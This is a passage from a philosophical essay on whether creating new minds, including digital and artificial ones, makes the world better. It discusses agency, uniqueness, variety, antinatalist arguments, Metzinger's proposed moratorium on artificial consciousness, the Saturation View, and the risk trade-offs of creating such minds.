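Another problem with promoting agency regardless of welfare is that it could give us a reason to create miserable lives. Suppose each rational agent adds 50 to the value of a world on top of its welfare. Creating an agent with a miserable life at welfare level −40 would then add 10 to the world's value. We could avoid this by counting agency only in lives worth living, but the value of agency would then depend on welfare.

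The consequentialist's best evidence may be a comparison between two universes. One contains only rock, and the other contains a society whose members reason together and keep their promises, and whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out. Many people will think the second universe is better. But they may be counting knowledge and friendship as part of what makes those lives go well, in which case they haven't imagined lives at welfare level 0. It is very hard to remove welfare from the example while leaving everything we admire in it.

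### Agents without experience

The argument from rational agency does not mention experience, so it might apply to agents that are not minds. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some artificial agents may have welfare even if they are not conscious. They have in mind programs that use a language model to record what happens, make plans and choose what to do. A character in a simulated village might plan a party, invite its neighbours and remember who accepted. Their argument is roughly this:

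1. Some artificial agents have beliefs and desires.
2. A life goes better, on several leading theories, when its owner gets what it wants or gains things like knowledge and achievement.
3. Consciousness is not necessary for this.
4. So some artificial agents may have welfare whether or not they are conscious.

The third premise is the most controversial. The defence of it is a thought experiment about a being that has plans, knowledge and achievements but no experiences. Suppose we give this being a single unchanging experience of a blank white field. It would be odd if its plans and achievements now began to make its life go well, since the white field has nothing to do with them.

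The example shows that having some experience isn't enough. Someone who thinks welfare requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, can accept this and say that the being must be able to feel pleased or disappointed about its plans. Defenders of the third premise can answer that things we never experience also affect our welfare. A man whose wife and colleagues secretly despise him seems to have a worse life because of it, even if he never finds out. But he is conscious, and he longs to be loved. His case shows that what is good for a conscious being can lie outside its experience, but it doesn't show that anything can be good for a being that has no experience at all.

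Livermore thinks moral value differs from, say, aesthetic value in its concern for others who have an inner perspective. He therefore rejects Moore's claim that an exceedingly beautiful uninhabited world is better than one as ugly as we can conceive, even if nobody could ever see either. Livermore sees no moral difference between them. A planet of busy agents with no experiences would presumably be uninhabited in the sense that matters to him. Hudson, whose position Donnie Self examines, went further and held that all intrinsic value lies in conscious experience.

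Without a requirement such as experience, it is difficult to say which things should count. Owe and colleagues report that the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor holds that every living organism has an innate inclination to continue and enhance its existence, and that Holmes Rolston thinks organisms value their own way of being whether or not they are capable of conscious thought. They note that artificial organisms might value theirs too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can exclude bacteria, which have no beliefs, but very simple artificial agents may still be a problem for their view. Suppose a million programs each want a counter to reach ten, and each succeeds a thousand times a second. If every satisfied desire counts equally, the programs produce a billion satisfied desires a second, more than any human population could. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that trivial desires count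 for very little, but requiring experience gives a less arbitrary reason to ignore these programs.

It therefore seems more likely that an agent needs experiences to have welfare, though none of these arguments proves it. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right instead, the total view gives a reason to create unconscious agents, but the reason is their welfare, not their agency. A Kantian who thought such an agent deserved respect would have no more reason to create one than to create a person.

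### Whether being unique makes a mind more valuable

The examples of rare stamps and Napoleon's hat suggest that a thing's value for its own sake can depend on its relations to other things. Shelly Kagan defended the same idea in 1998, with examples including the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. If a pen can be valuable for its own sake because of its history, perhaps a mind can be too because it is unique.

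Gwen Bradford points out that the value of uniqueness is in tension with the plausible idea that we have some reason to promote whatever is good. To see one difficulty, suppose a happy mind is worth 10 for its welfare and a further 15 if it is unique.

| World | If the bonus is for being unique | If the bonus is for a kind's existing at all |
|---|---|---|
| One mind | 10 + 15 = 25 | 10 + 15 = 25 |
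| That mind and an exact duplicate | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 + 15 = 35 |

In the first column, adding a happy duplicate makes the world worse, though it harms nobody. Worse still, if both already exist, painlessly killing one of them raises the value of the world from 20 to 25. The second column avoids both problems because the duplicate doesn't lower the original's value. But that column uses the same fixed bonus for each kind that we used to model Aquinas's angel and stone, so it is a version of the value of variety.

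Uniqueness is also extremely common. Supposedly no two snowflakes are alike, so if being unique were enough to make something valuable, every snowstorm would add a great deal of value to the world. One reply is that uniqueness adds value only to things that are already valuable, and only in the respect that makes them so. A unique sense of humour might make a mind more valuable, for example, but a unique favourite number wouldn't. But nearly every human being is unique in some respect worth caring about, so World B's second billion people would qualify as well as C's new minds. To favour C, we would have to say that greater differences count for more, and then we would be measuring variety again.

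A person's moral importance may not depend on being unique. Kamm (2012), in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, asks you to imagine discovering that you are a clone of a single parent. She doesn't think you would conclude that your rights had changed dramatically, because the value of a being is largely separate from how it came about. Her example concerns a person's origins, but we can extend it to uniqueness. If the person you were cloned from were still alive and exactly like you, killing you would be no less wrong.

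It is natural to say that each person is irreplaceable, and Bradford has also written about irreplaceable value, which is roughly the value a thing has if nothing equally good could make up for its loss. Something irreplaceable need not be unique, since two exactly similar people may each be irreplaceable. Velleman discusses a related puzzle about love. We treasure the people we love as special, yet we think almost everyone deserves such treatment, and if everyone is special then nobody seems to be. On his view, a peculiarity such as a crooked smile reminds us of a value that the person would have without it. We don't love people because their peculiarities make them more valuable than others.

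Stith (2004), in *The Priority of Respect*, thinks it is a mistake even to apply the word "value" to persons, because it suggests that we may destroy and replace them as we do things. He prefers "respect", because we respect people as individuals. His argument is useful even if we keep the word "value". If people are irreplaceable, creating a new person can't make up for killing an existing one. That is a reason to protect everyone who exists, but it doesn't bear on whether there should be more people.

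### First instances

MacAskill offers a better argument for creating new kinds of mind, based on the value of first instances rather than unique ones. Michelangelo's original *David* seems to have more value than any of its replicas, which are still valuable but matter less the more of them there are. Reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that if the first instances of so many other goods have extra value, the first instances of kinds of lives or experiences might too.

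One weakness of the analogy is that we admire the first expedition and the original *David* for what somebody did. The first expedition was a greater achievement than later ones largely because nobody had shown that the journey was possible, and Michelangelo had to make for himself the decisions that a replica copies. A new mind did not create itself, so any credit for its being the first of its kind belongs to its maker.

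MacAskill also gives a version of the argument for people who think that only welfare matters. They can say that the *David* had special value because it made a new type of experience possible. This reasoning applies more easily to minds. The first creature able to sense magnetic fields might have introduced a new kind of experience, whether or not anybody deserved credit for it.

But if all that counts is that each kind of experience occurs at some time, then a species that has lived for a million years has already contributed its kind of experience, and its extinction would remove only the welfare of its future members. We would then have more reason to create a new kind of mind than to save an old one, which most people who care about endangered species would find perverse.

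The philosopher Simon James takes the opposite view. According to Livermore, James thinks that part of the value of a rare or endangered species comes from its "lifeworld", its unique way of experiencing the world. On this view, extinction is bad because it ends a lifeworld, and each member of an endangered species has extra value because its existence helps to prevent that. So the last few bats of a species are more valuable than the same number of common bats, even if their inner lives are no happier. Ben Bradley also thinks rare species have extra value, but because they contribute to biological diversity.

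James's view does not imply that we should also create new lifeworlds. Livermore notes that James has made no broader claim about the variety of experience, and one can consistently think that the end of a way of experiencing the world is a loss but the absence of one that never existed is not.

### Experiments in living

People can also differ in how they live, and Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill valued these differences. Humboldt, a Prussian philosopher and statesman, argued in the 1790s that a person's true purpose is to develop his powers as fully and harmoniously as he can, which requires freedom and a variety of situations. Nobody can develop every human power, so people need to live with others who have developed different ones. Mill used Humboldt's sentence about the importance of human development "in its richest diversity" as the motto for *On Liberty* (1859).

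Several of Mill's arguments for variety are about its usefulness. One is the argument from experiments in living, discussed earlier. Another is that people differ too much to flourish under the same conditions, just as they can't all wear the same shoes. These arguments would lose their force if we already knew the best life for each person, and they don't favour C over B in any case, since welfare is the same in both worlds.

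Mill also valued individuality for its own sake, as a part of well-being. Someone who merely follows custom doesn't use their own judgement, and Mill thought such a life was worse even if custom guided it well. But this is a claim about welfare, and it doesn't require people to differ from one another, since a thousand people could think for themselves and all decide to become farmers.

He comes closer to a value besides welfare when he writes that people become noble and beautiful to contemplate by cultivating what is individual in them. This resembles the aesthetic preference that we found hard to separate from the intuition that variety is good. In another passage, he imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thinks exchanging men and women for them would be a considerable loss. He is objecting to replacing people with substitutes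 that do the same things without choosing to, which doesn't support creating more people.

Although Mill was one of the most famous defenders of variety among people, he saw little reason to want a much larger population, even if the earth could support one. He argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that people need solitude, and he would have been sorry to see every wild place ploughed up to feed a population that was larger but no better or happier.

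Someone could extend Humboldt's view to new kinds of mind. If it is good in itself for powers to develop, a mind with powers that no human has would make possible a form of excellence that the world now lacks. But if developing those powers is good only because it makes the mind's own life better, the reason for creating the mind is still its welfare. A reason independent of welfare would require that the excellence improve the world even if the mind gained nothing from it. Humboldt's own arguments concern what existing human beings need to flourish, and they do not support this further claim.

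### Keeping what we already have

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of existing valuable things, meaning that we have a reason to keep one even when we could replace it with something better. We often value the particular thing as well as the amount of value it contains, whereas someone who would always accept a slightly better replacement values only the amount. Cohen distinguished this from valuing a thing for personal reasons, as he valued an eraser he had owned for decades. He allowed that a large enough improvement could justify a replacement.

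Suppose a town could demolish an old library worth 100 to build one worth 104. If Cohen's reason to keep what already exists has a weight of 10, it outweighs the gain of 4, and the town should keep the old library. If the site were empty, the town should build the better one. The right choice depends on what is already there, so an axiology that compares worlds without considering their histories can't represent Cohen's view.

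Applied to minds, Cohen's bias would favour keeping an existing population over replacing it with a slightly happier or more varied one. It gives us no reason to create new minds, because there is nothing yet to keep. Nor does it count against creating them, unless they would displace something valuable. The second half of world C displaces nobody, so Cohen's view gives us no reason for or against creating it.

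Johann Frick makes a related argument about the human species in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), where he compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. The first is that its survival would increase the number of happy lives. The second, which fits his rejection of any general reason to create happy people, is that humanity has final value, and that trying to sustain it is an appropriate response to that value. Mogensen describes the same division in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, so those who think extinction would be especially terrible have to explain why it matters that others outlive those billions. Some appeal to the vast number of flourishing lives there could be, and others, including Cohen and Frick, to the importance of conserving something valuable that already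 exists.

Frick's view gives us a reason to create people, since humanity can't survive without new members, but only as many as its survival requires. A humanity with one billion people in each generation would survive just as well as one with ten billion. The same argument could apply to octopuses, if their kind has final value too. It would then be good to have enough young octopuses to continue the species, but this wouldn't be a reason to create a new species of intelligent mollusc.

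It is less clear what has to survive. The paper *‘Humanity’* observes that most people don't think humanity is just the humans now alive. They seem to think of it as more like a corporation, which can outlast its members. Frick himself leaves open what would count as humanity's survival. If humanity is a biological species, only human descendants can continue it, but if it is a tradition of thought and culture, minds of another kind might carry it on. That possibility matters to anyone who proposes replacing us with such minds. Even then, we would have reason to create them only because they continued something that already existed, and that reason would be weaker the less they resembled us.

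Cohen's bias would protect new minds as soon as they existed. If somebody created C's second population and later proposed replacing it with a slightly better one, the existing members could object, as we could, that they were already here.

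## Bad lives, and the case against any positive reason to add minds

Most of the lives we have compared so far have been good. According to the version of the risk-only view that concerns value, even those lives add nothing positive to the world. Its best-known defenders base this conclusion on suffering and frustration. Some deny that a new mind's happiness is any improvement on its never existing, while others accept that it is but rank it below preventing suffering.

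### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never exists.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Never existing has an advantage in the first row, but Benatar thinks existing has none in the second, because if X never exists, there is nobody to miss the pleasure. He concludes that coming into existence harms X overall if X's life would contain any pain, even if it would be a life of bliss with a single pinprick. A life of pleasure without any pain would be neither better nor worse than no life. This doesn't mean that people should end their lives, because those who already exist have an interest in going on, and a life can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting.

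Benatar's main evidence is that the table explains other things we believe. It explains the Procreation Asymmetry and why we feel sad for people who suffer on a distant island but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited one.

But the table doesn't support his conclusion if we read it as a score sheet. Suppose X's life would contain 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. Existing scores 90 − 10 = 80. Never existing scores 10 for the absent pain and nothing for the absent pleasure. Existing scores higher here, and in any life with more than twice as much pleasure as pain.

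Benatar rejects this way of scoring. He imagines two people called Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy can't recover quickly but never falls ill. The capacity for quick recovery is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. Benatar thinks that pleasures, similarly, are good for people who exist but don't make existing better than never existing. But quick recovery is good only as a remedy for illness, and most pleasures don't seem to be remedies for anything.

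Benatar says the absence of X's pain is good when judged by the interests X would have had. By the same standard, the absence of X's pleasure seems bad, since X would have had an interest in that pleasure too. Broome's objection to the neutrality intuition also applies to painless lives, because Benatar's view makes a painless life with a little pleasure exactly as good as one with a great deal.

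Benatar therefore denies that creating a mind is ever an improvement, even if the mind could not feel pain. He argues separately that human lives go much worse than we think, but a new kind of mind might have a better life than ours.

### Satisfied desires

Christoph Fehige reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of desire. In "A Pareto Principle for Possible People" (1998), he argues that a satisfied desire is no better than no desire. Suppose we give Kate a pill that makes her want the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House to be red, and then we paint the tree red. Fehige thinks we have done her no good, because creating a desire and then satisfying it leaves her where she started. On this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, all that matters is avoiding frustrated desires.

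On this view, a life with 1,000 satisfied desires and one frustrated desire is worse than no life, and a life with no frustrated desires is exactly as good as no life. Like Benatar, Fehige denies that adding a mind can make the world better in itself. But he avoids Broome's objection, because he can say that if Ann has no frustrated desires, having more satisfied ones doesn't make her life better. His view also gives no reason in itself to create the million programs that each want a counter to reach ten, since satisfying their desires adds nothing.

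One objection to this view is that it makes some very simple lives as good as a life can be. A creature that only ever wanted to stay on its rock, and did, would have a better life than a person who loved, learned and travelled but once wanted to catch a train and missed it. Kate's case is also unusual, because she has no reason to care about the tree and gets nothing from its being red except that her wish is fulfilled. If the pill had made her love music, and she then heard a great deal of it, we would be much more inclined to say she had gained something. Some pleasures also come without any earlier desire, as when someone turns a corner and is delighted by a view they didn't know was there.

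Fehige's defenders could say that the delight matters only because the person wants it while it lasts. But they would then have to explain why getting what one wants adds nothing to a life when failing to get it makes the life worse. The example of Kate's pill makes that asymmetry plausible for pointless desires, but not obviously for any others.

### Harm without consent

Seana Shiffrin objects to what creators do to the people they create. In "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), she imagines a rich man who drops gold from an aeroplane onto a neighbouring island because he can't otherwise reach its people. He tries not to hit anyone, but one piece breaks a man's arm. The gold is worth millions, so the injured man may be better off overall, but the donor still seems to owe him an apology and perhaps compensation.

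Shiffrin explains this by distinguishing two kinds of benefit. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him out of a burning car, because this saves him from something worse. Nobody may break his arm to give him a better memory, which would be a pure benefit. Life is also a pure benefit, because creating a child doesn't save it from anything worse. Yet parents impose pain, hard choices and eventually death on the child, who can't consent to life or leave it without great harm.

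This argument is about the act of creating new minds and doesn't address their value. Someone could accept all of it and still think world B is better than world A, just as the islanders are better off with the gold. Shiffrin thinks having children is always morally problematic, though not always wrong, and that parents may owe their children something for the burdens they impose.

The main reply is that the gold interfered with an arm and a life that the injured islander already had, whereas creating a child interferes with nobody. Shiffrin can answer that a harm is a bad condition to be in, whether or not the person was ever in a better one. That seems right about a child born in agony, but less convincing about a child with ordinary troubles who is glad to be alive, because we can't point to anything the child had a claim to keep.

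The makers of a new kind of mind might remove some of the burdens, for example by giving it an easy way to end its life. They might also design it to approve of having been made, but its approval would then be poor evidence that they had treated it well.

### When happiness cannot make up for suffering

Other philosophers accept that we can compare existing with not existing, but deny that happiness can offset suffering, or at least the worst suffering. Their views fall into three groups:

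- Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so happy minds add nothing.
- Lexical views allow that happiness is good, but hold that no amount of it can make up for any suffering.
- Threshold views hold this only of suffering above some level of severity, such as torture.

Only the strict view denies that new minds can add value. On the other two views, a new mind that never suffered too badly could improve the world. In practice the difference may be small. World B's second billion people have excellent lives, but an excellent life can still contain an hour of agony. If a thousand of them, one in a million, have such an hour, then on a threshold view their agony makes B worse than A, however happy everyone is the rest of the time.

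R. N. Smart's classic objection, from 1958, is that if only suffering matters, a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly ought to do it. Lexical and threshold views have much the same result if some people would otherwise suffer badly enough. Simon Knutsson has replied that the total view has a similar problem, since it would favour painlessly killing everyone if the killer could replace them with happier people. That is a fair point against the total view, but it doesn't make either conclusion easier to accept.

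Threshold views also have trouble near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 9 on a pain scale from 0 to 10. Then enough happiness could make up for a million years at 8.9, but no amount could make up for one minute at 9. A defender can say the threshold is vague, which makes the jump less abrupt but doesn't remove it.

The intuition behind these views is strong. Most of us would refuse a thousand years of pleasure if it came with a year of the worst torture imaginable. But this may show only that the worst pain is much more intense than the pleasures we can imagine, in which case enough happiness could still outweigh it. The people Caviola and colleagues surveyed gave extreme bliss and extreme suffering roughly equal weight.

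### Suffering that nobody can detect

So far we have assumed that we know how well the new minds' lives would go. With an unfamiliar mind, its makers might believe it was happy and be wrong. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, sets out the argument like this:

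1. We should not risk another explosion of conscious suffering on this planet, at least until we understand consciousness and suffering much better.
2. We have no good theory of consciousness, and no good theory of suffering that applies to any kind of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk.
3. It is unethical to run incalculable risks of this size.
4. So there should be a global ban until 2050.

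The size of the risk comes from copying and speed. A commentary by Metzinger (2025) raises the possibility that people could mass-produce conscious systems with the click of a mouse, and that these systems might suffer in ways we couldn't recognise, though the chance of this may be very low. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) adds that we can't reliably assess or relieve such suffering. The number of sufferers may also be uncertain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that the philosopher David Chalmers has asked how many subjects a single AI system supports.

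Suppose the makers of a mind are 90% confident that its life is at level 80, but there is a 10% chance that it is at −80. One such mind has an expected welfare of 64, and a billion copies have 64 billion. On the total view, a good bet stays good when copied, because copying multiplies the benefit as well as the mistake. The risk comes from the makers' ignorance, and copying changes how the bad outcomes are spread. With a billion copies, there is a 10% chance that all of them suffer. With a billion unrelated designs, each carrying its own 10% risk, almost certainly about 100 million will suffer. Someone who fears a catastrophe should therefore prefer the unrelated designs, while someone who most wants to avoid creating any sufferer should prefer the copies.

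Both cases are worse if we can't tell how a mind is faring. Otherwise, we could create one mind first and stop if it was miserable.

Metzinger doesn't have to claim that happy minds are worthless, but he does need a reason to give the risk of suffering priority over the chance of happiness, because an explosion of joy would be just as hard to calculate as an explosion of suffering. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) reads his 2013 article on the same subject as applying negative utilitarian ethics. In a Sentience Institute interview, *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he said that people who want to minimise suffering should err on the side of caution. A defender of the ban who isn't a negative utilitarian can argue instead that waiting would lose little, because we may still be able to create happy minds after 2050, whereas we can't undo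 suffering that has already happened.

Krzanowski objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error, like the claim that the number two is blue. In his view, it moves from facts about living creatures to imaginary machines, and then to real machines, without showing that the three have anything in common. This seems to dismiss the argument too quickly, because precautions are often about things that don't exist yet, and Metzinger needs only the possibility that conscious machines would suffer.

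Krzanowski also says that, for Metzinger, every conscious system suffers. This is hard to square with the four necessary conditions for suffering that he reports from Metzinger's paper:

- The system has conscious experience.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
- It can be in states that feel bad.
- It experiences at least some of its states as simply real and its own, without recognising them as representations.

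A conscious system that failed to meet any of the last three would not suffer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* concludes that engineers could eliminate the risk by reliably avoiding just one of the conditions. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) had already proposed a strategy based on Metzinger's earlier account of the self-model. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) considers whether something could regulate a system's behaviour as pain regulates ours, but without the suffering, and finds this doubtful. It would also be hard to check that a system had no states that felt bad, because we would need some of the understanding whose absence led Metzinger to propose the ban.

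*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) leaves open when the ban should begin, how long it should last, what it should cover, and what discoveries would justify ending it early or extending it past 2050. Metzinger intended his proposal as a starting point that researchers would gradually replace with more precise restrictions.

### Diverse Hell and Uniform Hell

If variety among good lives makes a world better, we might expect variety among bad lives to make it worse. MacAskill tests this with two worlds that mirror Variety and Homogeneity. In Diverse Hell, Satan creates an enormous number of people, each of whom suffers a different form of torture, some slightly worse than others. In Uniform Hell, he creates the same number of exact copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell.

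Uniform Hell contains more suffering, yet MacAskill has a weak intuition that Diverse Hell is worse. He looks for support in traditional pictures of hell, such as Dante's, which mostly contain many different torments. But the torments often vary because each punishment has to fit a sin, and Sisyphus's punishment is terrible partly because he must push the same boulder up the same hill forever.

The Saturation View gives the same verdict if it treats suffering the same way as happiness. In the nine-cell model, suppose Diverse Hell contains two people with lives of opposite edge types, at −9 and −8, and Uniform Hell contains two people with lives of the same edge type, both at −9. Diverse Hell scores about −5.73 and Uniform Hell scores −4.5, so Diverse Hell counts as worse even though everyone in it is at least as well off as the people in Uniform Hell.

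Baum and Owe came to tentatively prefer uniform pain by considering a version of the capsule test in which humanity must send three people in excruciating pain. They suggest that the existence of a type of pain might be bad in itself.

Livermore argues that only variety among good experiences makes a world better. If distinctive bad experiences counted too, a world could become better because someone with a good but ordinary life suffered in a sufficiently unusual way instead, which he rejects as sadistic. He also rejects the view that varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering, because how bad suffering is may have nothing to do with how common it is. He wants his view to imply that a larger population of sufferers is always worse than a smaller one, even if the larger population consists of one life lived many times. On his view, Uniform Hell is worse because it contains more suffering.

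This seems the most sensible of the three verdicts. When someone is tortured, it's hard to see why it should matter whether anyone else has endured the same torture. The same could be said about pleasure, which is a problem for anyone who thinks variety makes happiness better but doesn't make suffering worse. MacAskill has since suggested that the Saturation View could recognise many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience. Diverse Hell would then be no worse than an equal quantity of uniform suffering.

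Even if we give no value to variety among bad experiences, valuing variety can still give us a reason not to prevent suffering. Livermore imagines a programme that manages wild animals with humane contraceptives, feeds predators a vegetarian diet and gives them toys that behave like prey. He thinks we might have a reason to oppose it even if it prevented more suffering per dollar than improving conditions on farms, because half-tame animals would have less varied lives. This is presumably a poor reason from the point of view of most prey animals.

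### If suffering saturates, and if it doesn't

Anyone who holds that each further good experience of a kind adds less value must also decide how to count suffering as it accumulates. MacAskill thinks the difficulties this raises are the strongest argument against his view.

Suppose suffering saturates in the same way as happiness. Take a world in the nine-cell model where torture causes 6,000 units of suffering, all in one edge type. That suffering scores about −5.994, and its type can never score below −6, so any further suffering of that type can lower the score by at most about 0.006. Adding one person at level 0.009, whose life is barely worth living, raises the score by almost 0.009. So adding that person along with a trillion more victims of the same torture would improve the world. MacAskill calls this the problem of cheap suffering.

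Recognising only one type of bad experience wouldn't help, because all suffering would then add to the same total. Once there was enough of it, a completely new form of torture would add as little badness as more of the old one.

MacAskill replies that if the curve flattens slowly and the floor is very low, additional suffering would count for little only among astronomical numbers of near-copies. He also argues that any theory with a lowest possible value has a similar problem if we maximise expected value. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or take an option that adds one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it isn't. Near the floor, the trillion lives make almost no difference to the total value, so the theory implies that you should take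 the option.

If we instead let suffering add up without limit while happiness saturates, a little suffering can outweigh all possible happiness. In the nine-cell model, no amount of good can score more than 9, and a thousand lives at −0.009, each only just not worth living, would together score −9. A world that contained them along with every kind of joy would therefore be worse than an empty one.

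Tiny probabilities of disaster would also dominate our choices. A guaranteed 1,000 units of suffering would be better than a near-certain paradise with a one-in-a-million chance of 10 billion units, because the expected value of that gamble is about −9,991. Avoiding such results for happiness was one of the main attractions of the Saturation View, so it would be awkward to accept them for suffering.

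One compromise is to set the floor for suffering much further from zero than the ceiling for happiness. If the floor were −90 and the ceiling 9, some amount of sufficiently varied suffering would outweigh any possible happiness. MacAskill recognises this as a weak form of the threshold view and isn't sure whether it counts against the theory. Additional suffering would still count for little near the floor.

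The choice matters for the risk-only view because further good minds add less value as more of the possible kinds of mind exist. If the total badness of suffering has no limit, or a much larger limit than the total value of good lives, then in a large and varied enough world a new mind could add almost nothing good but could still add a great deal of suffering. Someone who began by valuing variety would then treat new minds mostly as a danger.

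A critic of the Saturation View raised a different worry in August 2026. Two lives can have the same total welfare even if one is calm and the other swings between ecstasy and misery. If variety is valuable, we might have a reason to prefer the second life and to keep widening the range of what minds can feel. A wider range would increase the risk of the worst suffering.

Neither MacAskill's theory nor Livermore's assigns positive value to misery itself. MacAskill doesn't treat a change in welfare level as a change of type, and Livermore assigns no positive value to variety among bad experiences. But MacAskill's theory favours intense joys over mild ones, because it assumes that barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the map. If the minds capable of the greatest joys were also capable of the greatest agonies, filling the rest of the map would require creating minds that could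 suffer terribly.

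## What the value of new minds would give us reason to do

If good lives make the world better, or if variety does, we have some reason to create new minds. We would still have to decide when to create them, how much risk to accept, and what to do if existing people stood to lose.

### Acting now, waiting and never acting

An invented example shows why a positive value need not be a reason to hurry. Let the future of existing minds and their descendants be worth 100, and suppose new minds would add 20. We have three options:

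- If we act now, there is a 5% chance that we lose everything. The expected value is 0.95 × 120 = 114.
- If we wait until we understand the dangers better, the delay costs 1, so new minds add only 19, but the chance of losing everything falls to 1%. The expected value is 0.99 × 119, or about 118.
- If we never act, the value stays at 100.

With these figures, the best option is to wait before creating new minds, and the worst is never to create them. It would therefore be right to oppose creating them this year, even though there is something to gain from creating them. Different figures can change this ranking.

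| Assumptions | Act now | Wait | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 114 | 117.8 | 100 |
| Delay costs 6 instead of 1 | 114 | 112.9 | 100 |
| Waiting does not reduce the risk | 114 | 113.1 | 100 |
| New minds add 4 instead of 20 | 98.8 | 102 | 100 |
| The risk is 20% now and 18% later | 96 | 97.6 | 100 |

In the last row, we should never act, even though new minds are worth as much as in the first row. A gain of 20 on top of 100 can justify at most a one-in-six chance of losing everything. The 20 is also an estimate, and the true value could be negative if the new minds suffered in ways nobody could detect.

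Other people's choices also affect whether we should wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, while we wait, a reckless rival creates new minds and runs a 50% risk of losing everything, and that we could prevent this by acting first. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 117.8 + 0.1 × 60, or about 112, which is less than 114. Persuading the rival to wait would be better still.

A larger prize can strengthen the case for waiting. If new minds would add 900 instead of 20, acting now is worth 950 and waiting is worth 989, so the advantage of waiting grows from about 4 to 39. It grows because we would have more to lose, while the delay still subtracts only 1. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

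People who want to wait and people who think new minds add nothing would both oppose creating them today. But in the original example, it would be worth spending up to almost 18 on research that made the later attempt possible. Someone who thought new minds added nothing would have no reason to fund that research, except to protect us from people who were going to create new minds anyway.

### Who bears the risk

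According to the version of the risk-only view that concerns action, new minds would be good, but this should not guide what we create. The view is appealing partly because, in the example, existing people bear the 5% risk while the additional 20 is good for somebody else. If we count only the future worth 100, acting now is worth 95, waiting is worth 99 and never acting is worth 100, however happy the new minds would be.

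New minds that we never created would have no complaint, but if an attempt to create them killed everyone, the victims would have a very serious one, and most of them would never have agreed to the risk. We wouldn't let a couple endanger their whole town to have a child, even if the child's life would be wonderful.

The people who most want to create new minds may also be the ones who estimate the risk. If they estimate it at 5% and it is really 18%, acting now is worth 98.4 instead of 114, and never acting would be better. A society that knew it was prone to this error might sensibly adopt a rule never to count the happiness of possible minds as a reason to endanger actual ones.

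These are good reasons to limit what the value of new minds can justify, but they don't show that this value gives us no reason to create them. Suppose we could create the second half of world C without burdening or endangering anyone. If its inhabitants' happiness or strangeness would make the world better, it is hard to believe that we would have no reason to create them. Frick would say that their happiness gave us no reason, but he would also deny that it made the world better, so anyone who thinks it does can't rely on his view. A more plausible view is that existing people have a right not to bear serious risks for the sake of new minds, and that the value of new minds helps us choose among the options that respect this right.

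### Minds with very strong claims

We might have to give up a lot for new minds even if nothing went wrong. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that minds running on computers might have much stronger claims to resources than humans have. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by it, is such a being. They also discuss super-patients, whose interests would count for more than ours because they had a higher moral status. Super-patients are more controversial, since many people think nothing can have a higher status than a human being, but most of the paper's argument doesn't depend on them.

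Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life that was millions of times better than the best human life, but noted that a large enough population has a similar effect. Digital minds could reach such numbers quickly because software is easy to copy. They might also need fewer resources than we do and experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasures.

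Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that digital minds could have more intense pleasures than ours. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its future offspring within moments, but no single meal could add nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made our pains stronger than our pleasures, and engineers would not have to copy that imbalance.

In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A utilitarian would give the energy to the digital minds. Many non-utilitarians would face similar problems because they believe in equal welfare payments and equal votes. A budget that paid ten billion people 100 each would pay a population of a trillion only 1 each, which might be plenty for a digital mind but far too little for a human. With equal votes, the digital minds could also outvote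 humans in every election.

If minds were easy to copy, individual lives could become very short. The owner of a computer might erase a mind and run a more productive version as soon as one came out. On the total view, nothing is lost if each replacement is at least as happy as its predecessor. Many people would still think that a mind erased after a week had suffered a great misfortune if it could have lived for centuries.

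A planner who cared only about total welfare would also have to decide how large each mind should be. It would be best to build vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, and a few giant minds if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size happened to be the most efficient. In either case, the planner would probably choose one very efficient design and repeat it. Someone who also valued variety would have a reason to build different kinds of mind, even if no humans were left to object to the repetition.

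### Before new minds exist, and afterwards

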